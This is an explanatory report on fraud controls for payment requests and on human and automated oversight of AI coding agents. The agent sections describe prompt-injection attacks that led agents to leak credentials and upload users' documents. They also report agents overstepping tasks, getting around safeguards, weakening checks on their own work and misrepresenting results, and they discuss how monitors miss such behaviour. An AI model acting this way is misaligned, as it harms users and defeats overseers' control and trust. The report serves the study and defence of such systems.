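A finance department or a family can set rules for requests for money that can work even against a perfect copy of a voice or face. In January 2024 the British engineering firm Arup lost HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, to a fraud that several ordinary procedures could have interrupted.

In mid-January, a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. The message concerned a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video meeting with people who appeared to be the officer and several colleagues. Arshad recounts that the employee put the doubts aside because they looked and sounded right. Everyone else in the meeting was fake. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee made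 15 transfers to five bank accounts over about a week, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office in Britain.

The employee was right to be suspicious at first, but a meeting that the fraudsters had arranged dispelled the suspicion without confirming anything. The Hong Kong news site HKFP (2024) quotes police as saying that the fraudsters had prerecorded the video and that it involved no dialogue with the victim, so one unexpected question might have exposed it.

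The table shows where each procedure could have intervened. It isn't clear which of them Arup already had.

| Procedure | When it would have applied at Arup | What could have defeated it |
|---|---|---|
| Calling back on a number already held | After the first message | Using a number given in the message |
| Code word | At the start of the meeting | Fraudsters who had learned the word |
| Second approver | Before the first transfer | An approver who attended the same meeting |
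| Matching the payee's name to the account | On entering each new account | Accounts that really were in the names given |
| Delay or limit | Before the money left | Nobody using the time to check |

### Calling back

An *out-of-band check* confirms a request over a second channel that the requester did not choose. The simplest version is to hang up and ring a number already on file. That call reaches the real person, however good the clone is. Arup's employee did something similar by contacting head office, and it worked, but a week too late. Del Mastro, the mother in the fake kidnapping case, also rang her daughter only after sending the money.

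Cases like these make up most of the evidence. *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) recommends verifying unexpected requests through a number or app that the recipient already trusts, but cites no trial of the advice. France's payment security observatory (OSMP) similarly suggests, in its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), that banks remind customers to call back if they are in doubt. That check still depends on suspicion, and at Arup the doubt had gone before the first transfer. A firm does better to require a callback for every request to pay a new account or change a supplier's bank details, since the type of request is stronger evidence than how the caller sounds.

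The callback number has to come from a record that predates the request. A fraudster can still get around this by asking a company to update a supplier's phone number one week and its account number the next. Criminals can also take over a mobile line by getting a duplicate SIM card, so that the callback reaches them. People in Britain who get a call supposedly from their bank can dial 159 to reach the bank itself, so they needn't look up a number under pressure. French banks and phone companies are studying a similar number.

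### Code words

Hyun, the marketing researcher, recommends a family code word, but very little testing supports it. Hyun's own research is about how a familiar-sounding voice makes people less wary, and Arshad's article cites no experiment on whether families remember their word or whether fraudsters can talk their way past it.

An example with assumed numbers shows how a family should use one. Suppose that genuine relatives forget the word 20% of the time, that impostors fail to give it 99% of the time, and that 1 request for money in 100 is fake. Among 10,000 requests, the results would be:

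| | Gives the word | Fails to give it |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 genuine relatives | 7,920 | 1,980 |
| 100 impostors | 1 | 99 |

A caller who fails the check has a 99 in 2,079 chance of being an impostor, or about 5%. For a caller who passes, the chance is 1 in 7,921. A pass is therefore very good evidence that the caller is genuine, but most callers who fail are also genuine.

People who treat a failed check as a sign of fraud will be wrong about 20 times in 21. They will be tempted to make an exception for a daughter who sounds upset and says she can't think straight, and the caller usually will be their daughter. But if they pay half of the requests that fail, about 50 of the 100 impostors will get money, rather than one. The rule has to be to pay only callers who pass the check, whatever the listener believes about the caller.

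Under that rule, a relative who fails the check isn't accused of anything and only has to prove their identity another way, such as by answering a callback. If callbacks reach nine in ten of the relatives who forgot, only 198 of the 9,900 have to wait longer. The costs assumed earlier also support this rule, because they make another check worthwhile whenever the chance of a fake is above roughly 1 in 1,000. A 5% chance is far above that threshold, and 1 in 8,000 is well below it.

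Keeping the word secret matters much more than remembering it. If relatives forgot the word 40% of the time, the chance that a caller who passed was fake would still be only about 1 in 6,000. If 10% of impostors knew the word, that chance would rise to about 1 in 800, and a pass would no longer be enough. It is therefore a bad idea to use a pet's name that appears on social media or to give hints to a caller who hesitates. An office has more trouble keeping a word secret because more people know it and some of them leave, so a callback through the company directory is probably better there.

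Del Mastro's case shows the limits of a code word. The caller ordered her not to speak, and he could have refused to let the supposed daughter answer questions. Refusing to pay also seemed to put her daughter's life at risk. Calling or texting the daughter from another phone, or having someone else do it, would have been more useful than insisting on the code word. The caller made that harder by keeping Del Mastro on the line and asking if anyone was with her.

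### Two-person approval

Many companies require one employee to enter a payment and another to release it. This helps only if the second person has separate grounds for believing the request. Suppose each approver lets through 30% of fakes. If they judge independently, 9% get past both, but if the second approver takes the first one's word two times in three, 23% do.

At Arup, an approver who had not attended the meeting could have phoned head office, but one who joined it would have seen the same faces and felt the same pressure. According to Tech Monitor, police superintendent Baron Chan said the gang exerted subtle peer pressure by filling the call with apparent senior leaders. At Fideuram, Molesini's instruction gave the finance staff no separate evidence that the request was real.

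Nearly every payment a second approver sees is genuine, so approval can become a habit, much as screeners miss more weapons when weapons are rare. The approver should therefore have to verify a fact rather than judge whether a request seems genuine. They could make the callback themselves, using the company's own records, and note who answered and when. Payment software could then block the payment until the note is entered.

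Measured effects are also missing for second approval. French police learned of 640 frauds in 2025 in which criminals deceived organisations into making transfers, according to OSMP. Losses were €43 million, up from €36 million in 2024, when there were 680 such frauds. These figures don't show how many victims required a second approval, or how many attempts a second approver stopped.

### Matching the name to the account

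Banks can check automatically whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the account. Britain's six largest banking groups introduced this check, called Confirmation of Payee, during 2020, and it now covers more than 99% of UK payments. Banks in the European Union have had to offer a similar service for euro transfers since 9 October 2025. The payer's bank queries the payee's bank before the transfer. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) lists four possible answers: match, close match, no match and verification not possible.

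The check works best when a criminal poses as a known supplier and substitutes a different account number, but it works badly when the criminal also chooses the payee. For example, if a fake chief executive asks for a payment to an unfamiliar company, and the account is in that company's name, the bank reports a match. The EU service also doesn't cover transfers outside Europe or in foreign currencies, so it wouldn't have applied to the money Fideuram sent to China and Hong Kong.

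PSR's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021) examined the British scheme's first year. Payments sent to the wrong account by mistake fell as a share of all payments, in both number and value. The effect on fraud was less clear, because scams that the check could prevent kept rising in a year when the pandemic was also pushing fraud up. But between the third and fourth quarters of 2020, such scams fell at banks that had the check and rose at those that didn't. The banks without it came to receive more scam payments of this kind than the six largest banking groups, despite being much smaller. Criminals had evidently moved their accounts to avoid the check, which suggests that it was an obstacle but that partial coverage mostly redirected the fraud.

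Many victims paid despite the name check. Fraudsters told them that the "safe" account was too new to produce a match, or directed them to accomplices' accounts, where the names did match. Once a victim had set up the payee, later transfers to it produced no further warning. The name warning accounted for a quarter of the payments that customers abandoned at four banks, but banks can't easily tell how many of those were scams.

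Mismatches are far too common for the warning to be a reliable sign of fraud. In early results from Luxembourg's banking association, ABBL, 14% of transfers produced no match and another 19% only a close match, largely because of how customers had recorded the names. The Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* lists other innocent causes, such as trading names, names cut short by software, and accounts that collect money for someone else. If 1 transfer in 10,000 were fraudulent, and every fraudulent transfer produced no match, about 1 in 1,400 "no match" results would be a fraud.

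Customers may already be clicking past the warnings. In France, about 80% of 180 million checks produced a full or partial match, and Natixis' *Verification of Payee* found little effect on the number of transfers. That is good for genuine payments, but the effect would also be small if people ignored the warnings. In a Latvian survey, half of those who had noticed the service said it had helped prevent incorrect transfers (Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*). Most of those transfers were probably mistakes rather than frauds, but the bank gives no figure for fraud.

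A company can use the same information better by making a match one condition of payment. If the name doesn't match, the company holds the payment until someone has called the supplier and corrected the record, which also prevents a future mismatch. A match alone shouldn't be enough to release the money, because accomplices' accounts can match too. Since May 2026, France has tried to catch such accounts with a national file of accounts that banks have flagged for fraud.

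### Delays and limits

A delay gives people time to discover a fraud while the money can still be stopped, because little of it is recovered later. In Britain, victims' banks recovered only 16% of the money in claims eligible for reimbursement, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026).

Holding doubtful cheque deposits has the clearest measured effect. Beau and Lasalle (2026) report in *Présentation du 10e rapport annuel* that French banks stopped €158 million of cheque fraud this way in 2025, or 41% of the attempted amount. They don't say how many honest customers had to wait for their money. Delays also suit cheques better than transfers, because with a cheque no fraudster is on the phone urging the bank to hurry.

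In Britain, banks may hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need time to investigate. The financial regulator, the FCA, proposed to judge this power by counting the delayed payments that turned out to be fraudulent and those that banks later completed. These counts would show what share of the delays caught fraud. The power may not protect a firm like Arup, because larger companies can agree with their bank to opt out of it, as the law firm Freshfields explains.

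Frontier Economics evaluated a broader change, a rule that has required British banks since October 2024 to refund most victims tricked into making payments, up to £85,000 each. The sending and receiving banks share the cost. In the following year, the monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year. Banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. They improved their monitoring, held more payments, and had specialist staff phone customers to help them spot scams. One firm that added several such controls, including holds, reported losses about 50% below its own forecast.

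The 21% isn't the effect of delays or name checks alone. The evaluation had no control group and did not assess Confirmation of Payee or the 72-hour power. Some fraud may also have moved to international transfers, which the refund rule doesn't cover. Losses on those transfers from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The evaluation found more friction for risky payments but little evidence of serious harm to genuine customers, and use of the payment system continued to grow.

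The refund rule puts the cost of a fraud on the organisations that can delay the payment, which gives them an incentive to do so. An employee who obeys a fake boss or a customer who believes the money is in danger has no such incentive.

Payment limits can burden genuine payers more than criminals. Since June 2024, France has capped most card payments by phone or post at €500 per card and merchant in any 24 hours. In 2025 the value of these payments fell by 21%, but fraud on them fell by only 7%, to €37.7 million, so the fraud rate rose from 0.271% to 0.322%. OSMP thinks many customers switched to other ways of paying, which was one of the aims, so not all of the fall was lost business.

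Whether a fixed hold is worthwhile depends on what it delays. Suppose a company waits a day before making any large first payment to a new account, one in 100 of these payments is fraudulent, and the average fraud costs €50,000. If the wait exposes half of the frauds, it saves €25,000 for every 99 genuine payments it delays. The wait is worthwhile if delaying a genuine payment by a day costs less than about €250.

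The Arup fraud ran for about a week without anyone noticing, so a delay on payments would have helped only if someone had used it to contact head office. A delay should therefore come with a compulsory callback. Limits also need to apply to the total sent to new accounts, because a limit on single payments can miss a large sum split into several transfers. At Arup there were 15 transfers, averaging about HK$13 million each.

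Banks can choose which payments to hold without relying on the customer to suspect anything. OSMP recommends looking for risky sequences, such as closing a savings account, adding a payee and raising a limit just before an unusual transfer. Some French banking apps also detect whether the customer is on the phone while approving a payment. Many people make legitimate payments during calls, so a call alone would raise many false alarms. It is more informative when combined with an unusual transfer to a new account.

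### Urgency, rank and exceptions

Fraudsters who pose as executives stress that the transfer is urgent and confidential, OSMP notes. Urgency discourages delays and callbacks, and secrecy keeps out the second approver. Genuine takeovers and legal settlements can also be urgent and secret, so a company needs a procedure for them before one arises. It could name two people who are cleared to approve confidential payments and can be reached at short notice, and hold the payment if neither is available.

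Rank is harder to deal with because a junior employee who questions a real executive risks annoying someone who controls their career. Saying "I need to be sure it's you" only when suspicious sounds like an accusation, so employees should call back after every such request to make the check routine. Executives can help by telling staff that they expect the call and will never ask anyone to skip it. The rule must cover executives' requests too, since an impostor could exploit any exemption.

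Even a few exceptions to a callback rule can let every fake through. Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests to pay new accounts, 100 of them fake, and waives the callback for anyone senior who says the matter can't wait. If 5% of genuine requesters and all the fraudsters ask for a waiver, the company checks about 94% of requests but none of the fakes. Because 495 of the 595 waivers go to genuine requesters, staff mostly see waivers cause no harm, and they grant the next one more easily.

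Victims can also unknowingly help a fraudster past a check. Criminals posing as bank staff persuade customers to approve fraudulent payments by saying that the approval will cancel them. An on-screen warning does little here, because the fraudster can explain it away in advance. The security researcher Steven Murdoch, quoted in IBS Intelligence, is concerned that name warnings could cause "warning fatigue" and let banks blame victims who ignored them. Coaching the victim is less effective against a check that the victim can't complete alone, such as a colleague's callback to head office or a hold that lasts until the fraudster is off the line.

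## How often do people stop a rare dangerous action by an AI agent?

People who supervise AI coding agents can start approving actions out of habit, just as a second approver of payments can, and they have far more decisions to make. In one experiment, 1,053 testers stopped a dangerous command about one time in seven.

### Permission prompts

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, works on the user's computer and originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Each of these *permission prompts* shows a proposed action, which the user allows or rejects. Nearly all the actions are safe, so the user has to notice the rare one that would delete a database or publish a password.

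A person who approves an AI agent's actions has much the same task as the bank clerk, but must spot dangerous commands instead of cloned voices. The main difference is that the danger can arise without anyone trying to deceive them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. It may go further than the user wanted, misjudge what an action will affect, follow hostile instructions hidden in a file or web page (known as *prompt injection*), or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic had seen the first two in its own work. In one incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of some code. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies.

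Unlike a fraudster, who tries to make a request look normal, an agent that has made an honest mistake usually shows the dangerous command openly. But the command can be hard to interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A few reports involved both problems.

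### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026 Anthropic made *auto mode* the default for most Claude Code subscribers. In this mode, a monitor checks the agent's actions and blocks those it judges dangerous, so the user sees few permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change partly with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

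Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They caught six, so the commands that auto mode missed were probably harder for people to recognise as dangerous too.

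Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change. The testers may have got used to the prompts, grown tired, or reasonably concluded, after many safe commands, that the next would be safe too. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers from the start.

But the decline explains few of the misses. If the testers had kept catching commands at the early rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143. The commands were clearly dangerous, so most people who approved one had probably not read it properly.

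The rate may be higher elsewhere. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also had a product change to defend, and its article gives no false alarm rate for either side of this comparison. A monitor that blocked 89% of all commands, safe or not, would have had the same score. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that constantly asking people to approve actions doesn't keep them safe, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands.

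### What approval rates can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex, but a high approval rate isn't enough to show that, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if 1 in 1,000 were dangerous.

Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. That suggests they give plans more thought, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and a user who rejects one may only be asking for a change.

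Users' settings are better evidence that they don't want to review every command. By June 2026, half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. About 62% had turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

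Switching the prompts off can be reasonable. Suppose a developer gets 100 prompts a day, spends five seconds on each, and 1 command in 10,000 is dangerous. A dangerous command then appears about once every 100 working days, after 14 hours of answering prompts. If the developer stops 13.6% of them, stopping one takes about 100 hours of answering prompts. That is worthwhile if the command would have wiped a company's customer database, but not if it would have overwritten a scratch file.

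Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This supports the experiment's finding, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different kinds of work.

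### Studies by other researchers

People stopped a larger share of unwanted actions in an experiment where such actions were common. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the task. People who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of those unwanted actions and about 6% of the actions the task required, which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

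Rarity may explain part of the gap between that 59.6% and the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, but so may Yan's prompts, which described each action in plain language. Going beyond the task also isn't always harmful. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have been glad it did.

Another group in Yan's experiment saw prompts only for the ten actions that a model had not approved. Seven of the ten went beyond the task, so unwanted actions made up 70% of this group's prompts instead of 39%. Yet the group blocked a slightly smaller share of them, 53.9%. Removing safe prompts doesn't guarantee that people will examine the rest more closely.

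The remaining participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. A rule set in advance protects people from a hasty click only if they choose "never", and these participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the unwanted actions.

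People can also be confident in work they have checked badly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied tests didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such errors. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

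Seeing the agent fail made participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came in the task right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the participants were checking finished code, not stopping an action. But if alertness fades this fast, an occasional visible failure won't keep a supervisor attentive through thousands of safe commands.

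Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other users was 67%, which was not significantly different.

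Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more incidents and see more prompts. This gives no support to the idea that more warnings would lead people to review actions more closely, though it doesn't show that awareness makes them careless.

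Many developers vary their attention by type of request. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 practitioners about permissions. Fewer than half said they read prompts carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is a sensible use of limited attention, provided the prompt makes clear what kind of request it is.

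### Fewer and larger decisions

If people can't read hundreds of prompts a day, a designer can send them fewer prompts, about things they are better able to judge. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of a reviewer who tires. In the model, sending the reviewer more actions to check makes the system less safe past a certain point, because each one uses up attention that a later one may need. This result comes from simulation, not tests on people.

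Approving a plan is one such larger decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that, among approval designs, plans and side-by-side views of file changes give users the most information, much more than the usual prompt, which shows a raw command on a single line. Plans also fit the decisions people already make. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

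None of this proves that people catch more dangerous actions when they review plans. A plan may not mention the dangerous step, especially if the agent adds it later. Most reviewers would approve "Delete old branches", but the agent could then choose the wrong branches. Plan review can stop an agent that has misunderstood the goal, but a different safeguard has to protect against harmful steps taken in pursuit of the right goal.

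If an agent's actions are reversible, people can undo a harmful one they failed to stop. When the agent edits files in a project that keeps every earlier version, the user can inspect the result and undo it, without having to predict the effect of each command. Deleted files could likewise go to a holding area for a week. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state clearly whether an action can be undone, which would let users save their attention for those that can't. Some harm is permanent, though, such as when an agent posts a password on a public website.

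### Limiting what an agent can reach

A *sandbox* is an environment that limits what an agent can do, whatever it tries. For example, an agent can't leak a password if the sandbox stops it from reading the password. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox that lets Claude Code change files only in chosen folders and connect only to approved internet addresses. The sandbox needs both limits because an agent with free access to the network could send out private files, and an agent with free access to files could undo the network restrictions.

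Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. If all the prompts it removed were for safe commands, prompts for dangerous commands would go from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,600. That is still too rare to keep anyone alert, so the sandbox helps mainly by making some harm impossible.

A sandbox, like a passkey, also works when the user has been fooled. In February 2026, in a test of Anthropic's defences, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. It looked like ordinary instructions, but one step told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The team ran the prompt 25 times, and the agent sent the credentials 24 times. A permission prompt would have left the decision to the employee, whom the email had already deceived. A sandbox that blocked access to either the credentials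 or the outside address would have stopped the theft.

Limits fail when they allow more than their designers realise. Another Anthropic product, Claude Cowork, let its agent contact Anthropic's servers because the agent needed them to work. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. The sandbox allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic now also checks which account each request belongs to.

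Tight limits also stop agents from doing useful work, since an agent can't update a live website without access to it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to such systems themselves, and acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step back for anyone who carefully checks each action. A team that makes a few of these changes a week could treat them like payments to a new account, and require a colleague to confirm what each one will affect before the agent proceeds.

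## How do automated monitors cope with rare misaligned behaviour?

A colleague can confirm a few high-stakes changes a week, but an agent also takes thousands of smaller actions, too many for anyone to confirm. Companies that build agents leave many of these to automated monitors, which check the ten-thousandth command as closely as the first. But because misaligned behaviour is rare, most of a monitor's alarms are false, and the people who review them get tired. Developers also have few real cases to test a monitor on.

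### How a monitor works

The designer of a monitor decides what it reads, how often it makes a judgement and how it scores what it reads. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 designs on about 6,200 agent transcripts, mostly simulated. A monitor typically rated the session's suspiciousness from 1 to 10 at each step and raised a flag when the rating reached a threshold. The designer sets this threshold, which is the monitor's criterion, so it doesn't drift upwards when targets are rare, as a person's can.

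Monitors did much better when they judged the agent's actions than when they judged the content of the messages. In 99% of comparisons, monitors that judged actions gave a higher score to a session where a prompt injection had taken over the agent than to one where the agent had ignored the injected instruction. Monitors that judged content did so in only 52% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

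An online monitor checks an action before it runs and can block it. An offline monitor reads the record afterwards, so it can reveal that an agent deleted a database but can't prevent the deletion. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as well timed only if it came after the agent's first harmful step and before the harm was complete. All the monitors did poorly on this measure when the harm emerged gradually over many messages.

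### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Claude Code's auto mode is an online monitor. It doesn't check file reads and other actions that can't change anything, or edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. A classifier checks everything else, using the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't mislead the classifier.

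The classifier starts with a quick filter, which outputs yes or no without reasoning and has instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, a slower reasoning stage re-examines it and makes the final decision. The reasoning stage can cancel false alarms, but it can't correct the filter's misses because it runs only on flagged actions.

Anthropic tested auto mode, when it was new, on actions from its own employees' sessions and on synthetic attempts to leak data.

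| | False alarms among 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses among 52 real dangerous actions | Misses among 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning stage | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous. Among a million actions, the quick filter flags 93 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 85,000 safe ones, so about 0.1% of the flagged actions are dangerous. The reasoning stage clears 95% of the false alarms but also clears ten dangerous actions. That leaves 83 dangerous actions and about 4,000 safe ones still flagged, and the dangerous share rises to about 2%.

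If the quick filter's scores followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold strict enough to cut its false alarms to 0.4% would have lowered its hit rate to about 59%, compared with 83% for the two stages together. The reasoning stage therefore improves sensitivity, and it is practical for Anthropic because it runs on less than a tenth of the actions.

The 17% miss rate rests on about nine misses, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic had so few cases because each one required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to notice and record it. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing from the sample, and they may also be harder for the classifier to spot.

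In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't give an agent permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every rewording did more harm than good.

### How rare is misbehaviour by agents?

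The rate of 1 in 10,000 is again an assumption, but there is some evidence for a similar rate. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring found a newer model, Mythos 5.1, getting around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. The model did so to finish the user's task. The figure doesn't include any cases the monitoring missed.

Misbehaviour looks much more common when researchers count whole sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions, including some from the public SWE-chat collection. In 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, the agent seriously weakened the checks on its work without permission, for instance by merging code that nobody had approved. In 1.8%, it seriously misrepresented how well the work had gone.

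The two sets of figures are compatible. If each session contains 200 actions and 2% of sessions contain one serious misdeed, then 1 action in 10,000 is a misdeed. False alarms also add up over a session. At a rate of 0.4% per action, about 55% of sessions with 200 checked actions would have at least one. A false alarm rate therefore means little unless the developer states whether it applies to actions or sessions.

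### When a false alarm costs one retry

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. It usually finds one, so the 4,000 false alarms in a million actions cause about 4,000 retries. If a person instead spent three minutes on each alarm, all 4,083 would take about 204 hours, or two and a half hours for each dangerous action caught.

People might also approve most of the dangerous actions, since only about one alarm in 49 would be real. If they refused flagged actions as rarely as the 1,053 testers refused dangerous commands, they would stop about 11 of the 83 dangerous actions that the classifier catches, while blocking flagged actions by default would stop all 83.

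Auto mode calls a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session, to guard against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 1 in 16 million. Retries often resemble the original action, so false alarms probably cluster, but three in a row are still much stronger evidence than one. The limit of 20 suits short sessions better than long ones, because an agent that took 5,000 checked actions would reach it through false alarms alone about half the time.

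Some monitors have to involve a person sooner. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it behaved in unwanted ways that earlier tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access and then added a monitor. The monitor reads the *trajectory*, the full record of a session, because steps that look acceptable one by one can lead to an outcome the user would not approve. It can pause the session and alert the user, who resumes it if the alarm was false.

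A false alarm here interrupts the user and leaves the agent idle, perhaps overnight. OpenAI made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious. It says it has since tuned the monitor to interrupt people less without weakening the safeguards. This is possible if the monitor got better at telling misaligned behaviour from acceptable behaviour, but if OpenAI only raised the threshold for an alarm, the monitor would miss more. OpenAI doesn't report the false alarm rate or the miss rate, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

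### What zero alerts can prove

OpenAI also monitors its employees' ordinary coding agents after the fact. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming.

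A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for people to read properly. Even if there were only 10 million trajectories and every alert was false, the false alarm rate would be 0.01%. That is close to the 0.009% that the fraud detector needed for half its alarms to be true. But a monitor can also raise few alarms because it misses real cases.

The absence of top-level alerts does limit how common they can be. If each trajectory has a probability r of setting one off, the probability of seeing none in n trajectories is

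(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

If misaligned behaviour occurs at rate r, the chance of seeing no cases in n trajectories falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So if no cases are seen, r is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 10 million trajectories, the limit is 3 in 10 million.

That is a limit on alerts. Misbehaviour could be more common, because the monitor flags only a share h of it:

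rate of misbehaviour ≤ 3 / (n × h)

Nobody knows h for scheming by real agents. The table shows how much depends on it.

| Share of such behaviour the monitor would flag | Highest plausible rate | Cases that could have occurred in 10 million trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 in 10 million | about 3 |
| 50% | 6 in 10 million | about 6 |
| 10% | 3 in 1 million | about 30 |
| 1% | 3 in 100,000 | about 300 |

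If a monitor catches none of the bad behaviour, a lack of flags puts no upper limit on how much occurred. This happened at Anthropic in a different kind of monitoring. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts that for eleven months a setting disabled both the filters for dangerous biology on contractors' chats and the log of what those filters would have flagged. About 133 million exchanges therefore produced no flags, which was no evidence of whether any involved misuse. Anthropic later scanned the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

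As evidence of its monitor's hit rate, OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had independently reported. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* argues that this tells us little if employees notice only the obvious cases. And if there were only ten reports, the hit rate for cases of that kind could still be as low as 74%.

The calculation also assumes that past trajectories resemble future ones. A new model may behave differently from the one that produced the clean record, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. OpenAI restored access to that model several weeks ago and has seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since, but only a limited group has been using it. If that group ran 3,000 sessions, a clean record would rule out only rates above 1 in 1,000, even with a perfect monitor.

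### What monitor benchmarks measure

Benchmarks make up for the shortage of real cases by including many artificial ones. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a harmless response. The misbehaviour includes insecure code, answers bent to please the user and solutions that exploit a loophole in the task. When 22 language models were tested on telling the two apart, their miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%.

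Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54), so some of the differences between them came from how readily they flagged a response. When a monitor had to quote evidence for its verdict, it missed fewer openly harmful responses but flagged many more harmless ones. Most of the models were fairly cheap, and stronger ones have appeared since.

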